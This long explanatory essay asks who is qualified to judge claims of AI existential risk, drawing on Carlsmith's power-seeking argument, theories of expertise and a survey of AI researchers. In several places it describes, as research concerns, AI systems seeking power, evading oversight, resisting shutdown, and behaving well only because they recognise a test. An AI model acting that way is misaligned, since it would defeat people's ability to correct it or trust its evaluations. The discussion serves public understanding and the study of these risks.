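# Is Technical Expertise Needed to Judge Claims About AI Risk?

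## What an AI risk claim consists of

An AI risk claim is a statement that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause serious harm. The most disputed claims are about human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over what AI systems do. People who build AI disagree about these claims, so legislators, journalists and voters have to decide whose judgement to rely on. The three main candidates are technical specialists, generalists and the public. Technical specialists research or build AI systems. Generalists use skills that are not specific to AI, such as forecasting, history, economics or philosophy. Most members of the public have neither kind of training, but they would bear the harm if the warnings proved right.

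An AI model is a computer program that developers train instead of writing its rules by hand. According to a 2024 description by AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about the future of AI, developers start from a random system and repeatedly modify it towards the behaviour they want. They can see what the finished model does, but they do not understand the mechanisms inside it. This is one reason why alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, is a research problem. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

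People in the field often reduce their view to a single number, informally called p(doom), which is their probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. Some people mean literal extinction by "doom", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people who both answer 10% may therefore have different events in mind. They may also have different causes in mind, since people could use powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has given 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, has given 10% to 20%, and told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

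### The claims inside one warning

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the probability above 10% within the next decade. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reported the warning and Senator Bernie Sanders's call for senators to meet about the danger. Hubinger gave one figure, but checking it would require investigating several different matters.

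The most obvious part of an AI risk claim is a prediction about what AI will be able to do, and by when. A system that escaped human control would have to plan over long periods, hide its actions, evade oversight and resist attempts to shut it down. Researchers can test present models for each of these abilities. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Claims about what models will be able to do in 2030 are forecasts, and tests of present models are only part of the evidence for them.

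The warning also depends on a claim about how training shapes behaviour, because ability alone does not make a system dangerous. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), points out that engineers design how a model learns but do not directly design how it behaves. A developer describes only approximately what is unacceptable, and a capable system under pressure to reach a goal may satisfy the letter of that description but not its intention. How often this happens, and whether better training can prevent it, are questions for people who study AI models closely.

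An AI risk claim also includes assumptions about how companies and states will behave. A laboratory may have doubts about a model and release it anyway because a competitor is close behind, or a government may decline to regulate for fear of falling behind another country. Bengio's evidence on this point comes from outside computer science. He cites the fossil fuel companies and the drug thalidomide as cases in which profit and public safety diverged. He also separates the technical problem of controlling AI from the political problem, which he calls the coordination problem. He argues that if every country and company could coordinate perfectly, humanity could refrain from dangerous experiments and would not absolutely need to solve the control problem. The danger of leaving the technical problem unsolved therefore depends partly on politics.

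A claim about AI risk also depends on how society would respond once something had gone wrong. People might notice early failures and correct them, or they might get used to them. A reader who accepted Hubinger's figure would still have to ask how much risk is acceptable, and in exchange for what. Bengio judges that medical breakthroughs that quickly doubled life expectancy would not be worth a risk that everyone dies. That is a value judgement, which no experiment on a model could confirm or refute.

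### Carlsmith's argument in numbers

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, broke one version of the warning into steps. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021, concerns AI systems that seek power nobody intended them to have. Power is useful for many different goals, so a system with almost any badly chosen goal might have a reason to acquire it. Carlsmith concentrates on this kind of failure because a system that does not seek power will not fight to keep it when people intervene, which makes its malfunctions easier to contain.

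Carlsmith limits the argument to APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world good enough to represent what would follow from gaining power over people. He then sets out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column of the table below is based on the reasons he gives for each probability.

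| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Knowledge that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | AI research, computing trends, forecasting |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Engineering, economics |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that will not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Alignment research, knowledge of how companies decide |
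| Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | AI research, regulation, international relations |
| The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Security, politics, the history of crises, AI research |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Ethics |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

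His reasons for these estimates are both technical and social. The premise about the difficulty of building safe systems looks like the most technical of the six, and he supports it partly with the technical argument that developers select models for behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding the models' objectives. But he goes no higher than 40%, partly because liability, regulation and public backlash would make companies reluctant to deploy a system they were unsure of. On the premise about a trillion dollars of damage, he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings first, but he doubts that the world would respond well enough, and he cites climate change as a reason for pessimism about international cooperation. A machine-learning researcher has no obvious advantage over a political scientist in judging how well countries would cooperate.

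Changing one number at a time shows how much the total depends on each. Someone who thinks progress since 2021 has already settled the question of capability could replace the first 65% with 100%, which would raise the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. Changing only the premise that the damage grows until humanity loses power has a larger effect. Carlsmith gave this premise 40%. The forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to its superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts across many subjects, and their median for this one was 5%. Using that figure with the rest of Carlsmith's original numbers lowers the total to about 0.6%. Capability still matters, because anyone who thought APS systems impossible before 2070 would bring the total to zero for that reason alone. But a person could know everything about the pace of AI progress and still be far off on the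 final figure.

The superforecasters' other answers support the same conclusion. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports that they were more worried than he was about the first half of the argument, giving 80% for feasibility, 90% for incentives and 58% for the difficulty of alignment. They were much less worried about what would follow, giving 25% for the trillion dollars of damage and 40% for the claim that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith did not adopt their figure for this last claim, partly because he regards it as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics.

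All of these numbers are subjective estimates. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations are on his mind. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah entered his own figures before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah calls such differences tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. The agreement is some evidence that the total wasn't peculiar to Carlsmith, but weak evidence that it is right, since both men used the same six premises.

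In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his own total from 5% to more than 10%. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building destroys the entire future of the human species. The later estimate has no 2070 deadline and does not mention power-seeking, so it is not quite an update of the same quantity, though the upward direction is clear.

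### Probability, logic and decision

Carlsmith's critics have mostly disputed his figures, but some have questioned the structure of his argument. Splitting it into six premises may make the estimate too low, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, and each extra premise then lowers the product. When judging a later premise, people may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems and adds that his total is strictly a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. As a check, he shortened the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he concedes that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

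Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, has a more basic complaint. Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to occur. Lifland thinks it would be better to ask what would have to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and suspects that Carlsmith's framing leads readers to estimates that are too low. The superforecasters' answers give the worry about long chains some support. Their six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but when they judged the whole argument at once they gave 1%. (Medians from a group need not multiply neatly, so the gap is not proof of an error.)

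Judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises takes care more than technical knowledge. One argument that AI Impacts lists is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, AI will be like a species with abilities superior to ours, and so AI will dominate humans. It also lists the counterargument that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. An attentive reader with no relevant degree can assess that reply. Without technical knowledge, though, that reader could not say how likely a particular training method is to produce a deceptive model. Estimating a probability requires knowledge of the subject, and the table above shows how many different subjects are involved.

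Deciding what to do is a third task, and it requires more than knowing the probabilities. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), imagines two rival countries that could each build superintelligent AI. The chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the first country expects its rival to race ahead regardless, rushing lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and leaves the country in charge if humanity survives. If it expects the rival to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. With the same three probabilities, the better choice depends on what the rival is likely to do and on how much the country values a world order of its own making.

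Axios describes the pressure on AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. Carlsmith's example differs because each country may prefer restraint as long as it can count on the other to do the same. Deciding which description fits the real contest is partly a judgement about governments and companies and what they value.

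Carlsmith's own career shows that an estimate of risk does not determine what someone should do about it. In the essay that gave his double-digit probability, he wrote that the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence. He also explained that he was joining a company trying to build it because others might build it anyway and he thought he could do more good inside. A reader could accept his probability and his reasoning about the risk and still think he should have turned the job down.

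## What expertise is and how an outsider can recognise it

Someone who cannot weigh Carlsmith's six premises alone may defer, which means adopting another person's judgement because of who that person is, without assessing their reasons. They must still choose whom to defer to. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% and Geoffrey Hinton's of 10% to 20% call for very different responses, and a reader with no settled view has nothing to check them against. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem in *Experts* (2001). Scientists can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own, but a novice has no opinions in the field that they trust enough to use this way.

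Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, more than the great majority of people have, and the skill to use them to answer new questions. By this definition, a reputation for expertise doesn't make someone an expert, since a whole society may be wrong about who knows what. Goldman also distinguishes a field's primary questions, which are its main ones, from its secondary questions, which concern what evidence exists and what prominent researchers make of it. Someone who has mastered only the secondary questions is an expert in a weaker sense. On AI catastrophe, an outsider can find experts in the weak sense much more easily than in the strong one, because many people know the arguments thoroughly and can say who holds which view, but nobody can yet show that they have the true answer to the primary question.

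### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice could use to choose between two experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

A novice who listens to the arguments can check only some of the statements in them. Technical vocabulary is only part of the difficulty. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse an argument with two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone can understand this argument, but understanding the second premise does not help much in finding out whether it is true.

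Goldman suggests that a novice who cannot check experts' answers can still judge them indirectly, by how they handle objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice in debating. The method helps little with AI risk, because both sides have answers ready. Bengio's 2024 essay responds to the objections to his worries one by one. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, because it depends on dubious assumptions about the evolution of life, intelligence, technology and society, and because a superintelligent system would face many physical limits.

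The novice might count experts instead. Goldman's objection is that agreement adds evidence only if the people who agree are at least partly independent of one another. He shows this with Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for the facts that experts X and Y believe it. On learning that both do, the novice should multiply their odds on H by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

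The first fraction is the evidence from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. Suppose the novice starts at 10%, and X is twice as likely to believe the claim if it is true as if it is false. X's belief should then raise the novice's estimate to about 18%. A second expert who is equally reliable and reached the same view separately would raise it to about 31%. But if Y copies X, or agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the second fraction equals 1. The estimate then stays at 18%, and it would stay there even if a thousand people copied X.

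On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Noema reports that some of the field's leading experts signed it. They had probably read many of the same arguments and knew of one another's views, so each additional signature adds less evidence than the one before. The same is true of researchers who dismiss the danger because their teachers did. David Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions does not hold in general. He is partly right, because people who choose carefully whom to follow provide some evidence that their leader is reliable, even if they then copy every opinion. But to use that evidence on AI risk, an outsider would need to know how the followers chose, which a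 list of signatures doesn't show.

Credentials are a less direct form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning certifies that someone can do research in that field, but no comparable qualification exists for predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Distinguished people therefore enter the debate with credentials from other fields. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, gives the example of Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on quantum computing who took a year's leave from his university in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson said in a talk that November that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". A novice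 should therefore not expect either community to assess the other's members neutrally.

Outsiders can often get evidence about interests more easily. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Evidence about interests helps a novice choose between two experts when only one is clearly biased. But in the AI debate, a company employee may own shares that would lose value under strict regulation, while a safety researcher may depend on donors who already believe the danger is great. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do when all the experts may be biased, and suspects this is usually the case.

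A bias shared by a whole field is even harder to detect, because the colleagues a novice might consult share it. Critics have accused AI researchers of biases in opposite directions. Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that AI researchers have tended to make bold predictions since the field's early days, partly because its basic assumptions are vague and partly because excitement about AI brings money and influence. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), by a researcher with ten years in the field, describes a culture of playing down the danger. The researcher once assumed that colleagues had good reasons not to worry about extinction, but came to believe that the main reasons were cultural and historical, dating from earlier cycles of hype. Both accounts could be right, since researchers can exaggerate what AI will achieve and still avoid thinking about its worst possible effects.

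Outsiders sometimes treat the social origin of an idea as evidence of bias. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) objects to a *Washington Post* article that described existential risk from AI as derived "from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". Price used to be academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is not neutral, but his objection is sound. An idea's origin does not show whether its supporters profit from it, let alone whether it is false.

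Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a statement that only experts can assess today. His example is a prediction that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people today could say whether it is correct, but anyone there on the day will be able to check by looking up. Somebody who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others do not.

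A prediction of human extinction does not become checkable in this way. If it came true, nobody would be left to credit the forecaster, and if the century passed safely, that would not show that a forecast of 10% was wrong. Goldman also says that track records are most impressive on questions with a very large number of possible answers, such as which medicine will cure a patient, because a lucky guess is then unlikely. The question of whether AI will destroy humanity has only two possible answers. An outsider can still check what someone predicted about AI's abilities, its economic effects or governments' reactions to it. Those records are evidence of skill at predicting catastrophe only to the extent that the same skill applies to both, which is disputed.

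### Contributory and interactional expertise

Goldman's novice remains a novice, but in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) consider people who learn a good deal about a field without joining it. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field competently with its practitioners without being able to do the work. Because they value experience more than certificates, they hold that people without scientific qualifications can have contributory expertise. They give qualified scientists no special authority outside their own specialism, and put them in the same category as other citizens on technical questions far from their own work.

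Collins tested the idea on himself. He first interviewed gravitational wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s he spent about ten years attending almost all their conferences and workshops. He could not do their calculations or help build their instruments. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how one of the physicists wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the sociologist. Seven said they could not tell, and two chose Collins as the real physicist.

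In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, Collins took a harder test. It had eight new questions, and more kinds of people answered them. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, for a maximum of 32. The table shows the average totals.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists familiar with Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
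|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

Collins came close to matching the specialists, which suggests that a journalist, official or philosopher could learn to assess technical claims about AI without ever training a model. It would take years of contact with people who do. They would also have to keep up with AI research, which has moved much faster than the physics Collins studied. Even there, he thought the physicists had got one answer wrong, about why a detector should be underground, and then discovered that his own explanation was ten years out of date.

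The astronomers and astrophysicists did only slightly better than the social scientists, although they worked alongside the specialists. By analogy, a computer scientist from another specialism may know less about how a large language model behaves than their job title suggests. The last column is more discouraging for Goldman's novice, because the two social scientists with no connection to the subject gave everyone nearly the same marks. Two physicists from a university where few people worked on gravitational waves did little better, giving the specialists an average of 22 and everyone else, including Collins, an average of 18. If other outsiders are like these, they cannot pick out the experts by reading what people write. However, the test was small, and its questions had answers that specialists could mark, whereas no panel of markers knows whether AI will escape human control.

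Specialists also know whom to take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming to link gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists what they thought of it and found that he was the only one who had read it. Weber's credibility was already too low for them to bother, though to an outsider the paper looked like work that might win a Nobel Prize. Someone outside AI research who reads an alarming or reassuring paper about a new model likewise can't tell from the paper whether the people nearest the work ignore it, or whether they are right to.

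An outsider can watch a test and still be unable to judge what it shows. In July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the kind used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that if this did not convince them, nothing would. Collins and Evans report that other experts noticed two things viewers had no reason to look for: the board had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon, which might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and there were no rails beyond the point of collision that could have pierced the flask. To judge a recording of a chatbot resisting or accepting shutdown, a viewer would likewise need to know what instructions the model had and how many other attempts the testers left out.

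### When to trust an expert's intuition

Even real experts are good at some judgements and poor at others. The psychologists Gary Klein, who had studied the successes of experienced firefighters, and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, expected to disagree about this but found in 2009 that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* gives two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to reliably indicate what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn those signs. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus among researchers that such expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

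Nurses in a neonatal ward met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests did, even though they could not at first explain how. Traders who pick individual shares fail the first condition, because the market price already reflects any reliable public signal. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasters fail it too. They argue that nobody could have predicted the twentieth century, because the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao might have been female.

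Nobody who judges the risk of an AI catastrophe meets both conditions. Engineers who train models get plenty of feedback, because they can measure the results of every change to the data or the method. That experience can give them good intuitions about the next training run, but it gives them no practice in recognising the approach of a catastrophe that has never happened, or in predicting how governments would react. Safety researchers learn from experiments on existing models and have to extrapolate to more capable ones. Superforecasters get prompt feedback on questions that resolve within months, but not on what happens by 2100. Historians can study many crises without ever finding out whether their own predictions about the next one were accurate.

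Kahneman and Klein call it fractionated expertise when a professional is skilled at some tasks but not at others. Neither the professional nor an observer can easily see where the skill ends, so success at familiar tasks makes the professional confident about unfamiliar ones too. Kahneman and Klein conclude that a person's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether their intuition is correct. This is a reason not to give a figure of 99.99% extra weight just because it expresses near certainty.

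Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who felt patients' tongues to predict which of them would develop typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was giving them the disease. Tests could mislead AI developers in a similar way. If a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, every test would strengthen the developers' trust in it.

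These conditions apply to intuition, so they do not rule out learning from an explicit argument. A proof that some training method always produces power-seeking systems would be good evidence whether or not its author had seen a disaster. But most estimates of AI risk mix argument with intuition. Carlsmith's argument has six steps, for example, and he relied partly on intuition to assign them percentages.

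*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more radical argument that a physician's reading of an MRI scan deserves more weight than an eight-year-old's, but that their judgements of a coming apocalypse may deserve equal weight. This is somewhat plausible for a single probability assigned to a distant event, but it goes too far for the claims behind that estimate. For example, an AI researcher may have spent years studying whether current models can detect that they are being tested, which an eight-year-old would know nothing about.

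### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) studies experts in one field who pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence or the skill to interpret it. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and concluded that it did not have the effects he claimed.

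Pauling crossed an obvious boundary. Ballantyne thinks a subtler kind of trespassing is much more common, and that it arises from "hybridized questions", which can be answered reliably only with evidence or skills from two or more fields. One example is what caused the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which concerns palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. Another is whether Carlsmith's argument succeeds, and anyone who gives a confident overall estimate for its six premises is probably trespassing in at least one field.

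Stephen Hawking, who warned in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, was a cosmologist, and his knowledge of black holes gave him no evidence about how AI systems learn. AI engineers are in a similar position when they say that no government will ever agree to slow down, or that voters will demand regulation after the first serious accident. They know the technology, but they have no special knowledge of how treaties succeed or how voters respond to accidents. People notice more readily when a physicist is speaking outside his field, because "AI" is in the name of the subject and an AI engineer seems to be an expert on all of it.

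Ballantyne examines three defences a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. An engineer could point out that experts are poor at long-term political forecasting, but this should make the engineer less confident about politics too. Another defence is that evidence from one's own field settles the question. A theorist who believed that nobody could ever control superintelligent AI might consider politics irrelevant, but would have to explain why so many informed people remain unconvinced.

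Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that skills carry over from one field to another. Psychologists have found that this happens mainly between similar tasks. In a 1941 experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots than other boys to hit an underwater target after the experimenters changed its depth. Skills can also carry over when they should not. When researchers asked schoolchildren the age of the captain of a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, about three quarters worked out a number. Ballantyne thinks a transfer is more plausible when the two problems share a deep structure. A physicist's mathematics may well help analyse how a neural network learns, but there is much less reason to expect it to help predict what a company's board will do.

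Ballantyne thinks people can trespass responsibly by learning the other field, limiting their confident claims to narrower questions, working with people who know what they do not, or making their claims conditional. For example, an engineer can say what a system will probably do if companies deploy it without further safeguards, and leave others to judge what companies will do. Collins and Evans add that collaboration requires only one side to learn to speak the other's language. A political scientist with interactional expertise in AI could combine knowledge from both fields even if the engineers had never studied politics.

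Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but that a justified trespasser must also have a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If AI researchers alone decide that catastrophe is a question for AI researchers, they exclude political scientists and philosophers without showing that they can answer the parts of it that those fields study.

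### Three hard cases

Eliezer Yudkowsky has no university degree. He has written about the dangers of superhuman AI since around 2000, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A test based on credentials would exclude him, but Collins and Evans would consider his experience. He has helped formulate problems that alignment researchers work on, such as how to design a system that does not resist correction, which is some evidence of contributory expertise in alignment theory. It does not show that he knows how to train a frontier model. Researchers who know how to train one could test him in an imitation game like Collins's.

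A more basic disagreement is whether anyone can be an expert in alignment theory of his kind. Collins and Evans separate this question from how skilled a person is within a field, because an astrologer may be highly skilled at astrology. They admit that they have little to say about how to decide which fields count. The *Washington Post* article that Price criticises quoted people who thought claims of existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". Collins seems to have become stricter since 2002. Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* cites a reviewer of his 2014 book who says that Collins now denies specialist status to anyone outside the scientific community. Yudkowsky has published much of his work online instead of in journals, so his status on that view would depend on whether alignment researchers count as part of the scientific community and whether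 he counts as an alignment researcher.

Yudkowsky is clearly an expert, in Goldman's weak sense, on the arguments for AI catastrophe. But his near-certainty that superhuman AI would kill everyone if anyone built it soon requires expertise in the strong sense, and he has no record of predicting comparable events by which an outsider could recognise that expertise. The lack of such a record is a much bigger problem than his lack of a degree.

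Geoffrey Hinton has the credentials that Yudkowsky lacks. He shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for fundamental work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI models. When he left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and leaving removed one conflict of interest. He clearly has contributory expertise in how networks learn, so he is worth hearing on whether they might become more capable than people.

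Hinton's expertise in neural networks does not automatically extend to predicting what society will do with them. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals were still hiring radiologists long after the five years had passed. The prediction depended not only on image recognition but also on medical regulation, legal liability and the rest of a radiologist's job. One failed forecast does not discredit him, but it does show a limit of his expertise. His estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe includes the same kind of social prediction on a far larger scale.

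Yuval Noah Harari has a doctorate in medieval and early modern military history and became famous for books about the whole human past. In *Nexus* (2024) he argues that AI differs from earlier information technologies because it can make decisions and create ideas by itself. He also says that printing helped to spread witch-hunting manuals as well as science. Harari has the training to defend the claim about printing, and other historians can check it against the documents. But the claim about AI's independence needs evidence about actual models, and the sales of his earlier books don't show that he can supply it. He would need interactional expertise or a collaborator who works on models.

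Historians' skills are of some use outside their specialty. Ballantyne describes a study in which the educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high-school students conflicting documents about the 1775 Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other periods did better than the students because they asked who had written each document and why. Harari could use the same habits to question a technology company's account of its own safety record. They would not be enough for him to judge whether AI will resemble the printing press, which takes knowledge of both technologies. Even with that knowledge, the comparison might fail in some way nobody has thought of.

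## The argument for leaving the judgement to AI specialists

Most people take a doctor's word on whether a drug is safe and an engineer's on whether a bridge will stand. By analogy, technical specialists should judge whether AI could cause a catastrophe. At its strongest, the argument for this view has four premises:

1. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe depends mainly on how AI systems work.
2. Few people other than technical specialists understand how AI systems work.
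3. People who understand how AI systems work can judge whether they will cause a catastrophe.
4. Specialists' interests do not distort their judgement.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should defer to the specialists. The specialists only have to be better than the other available judges, so a critic who lists their failed predictions must also show that historians or voters would do better. But an AI risk claim has several parts, and the premises may hold for only some of them.

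### How much depends on the technology

The first premise is strongest for claims about existing models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses, among other things, the risk that misalignment in the company's models causes a catastrophe. Anthropic supports its conclusion with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting undetected and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. The evidence for this last claim comes from earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models and its tests of them. Nearly all of it concerns what models can do, how training shaped them or how well the company watches them, so a political scientist could add little.

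Forecasts for the coming decades depend on much more than this. Carlsmith's total fell greatly with a change to his premise that the damage would grow until humanity lost power. That premise is at least as much about politics and security as about machine learning.

Technical knowledge could still be enough to rule out the risk of losing control to a machine. If researchers proved that no machine could ever outperform people at tasks that confer power, nobody would need a theory of international relations to dismiss that risk. A proof that such machines would be uncontrollable would not be enough to confirm it, because people might not build and deploy them. Researchers have neither proof, so for now the first premise is only partly true of the most disputed claims.

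### What specialists know about AI risk

Specialists do not fully understand AI systems either, but they know of far more experimental results and have far more practical experience than anyone else. However, a specialist can have this knowledge and experience without having studied the arguments about AI catastrophe. Many of those arguments are informal, and a lawyer who has read them may know them better than an engineer who has not.

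Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines how familiar specialists are with AI safety research. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people who had either worked in machine learning for at least a year after graduating or published a peer-reviewed paper, and 111 replied. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 100 others were PhD students, and about 20 were LinkedIn connections. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey, so they are a narrow sample of their field.

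In the survey, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the paper's table of results). The statement mentions no probability, so agreeing with it does not imply expecting a catastrophe. 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Some respondents must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve a researcher's attention.

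Field also asked how well respondents knew certain concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. A system that designs drugs and one that schedules trains would both achieve more with extra computing power, and neither would achieve anything after a shutdown. Carlsmith's argument relies on this idea. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract therefore exaggerates the specialists' ignorance, but it is still striking that so few knew one of the main ideas behind the warnings.

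They also had gaps in their knowledge of machine learning. 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook principle of choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data. Most AI specialists specialise in some part of AI. Field quotes Yampolskiy's comparison with software developers, who are not necessarily experts in cybersecurity.

Respondents' opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. They also knew more than the first group about AI safety research, but slightly less about practical machine learning. The table gives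 average agreement with five of Field's nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
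| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers look like a different population, but they made up only 9.3% of respondents, which is about ten people at most. All nine of their published averages are exact multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of the researchers answered these questions.

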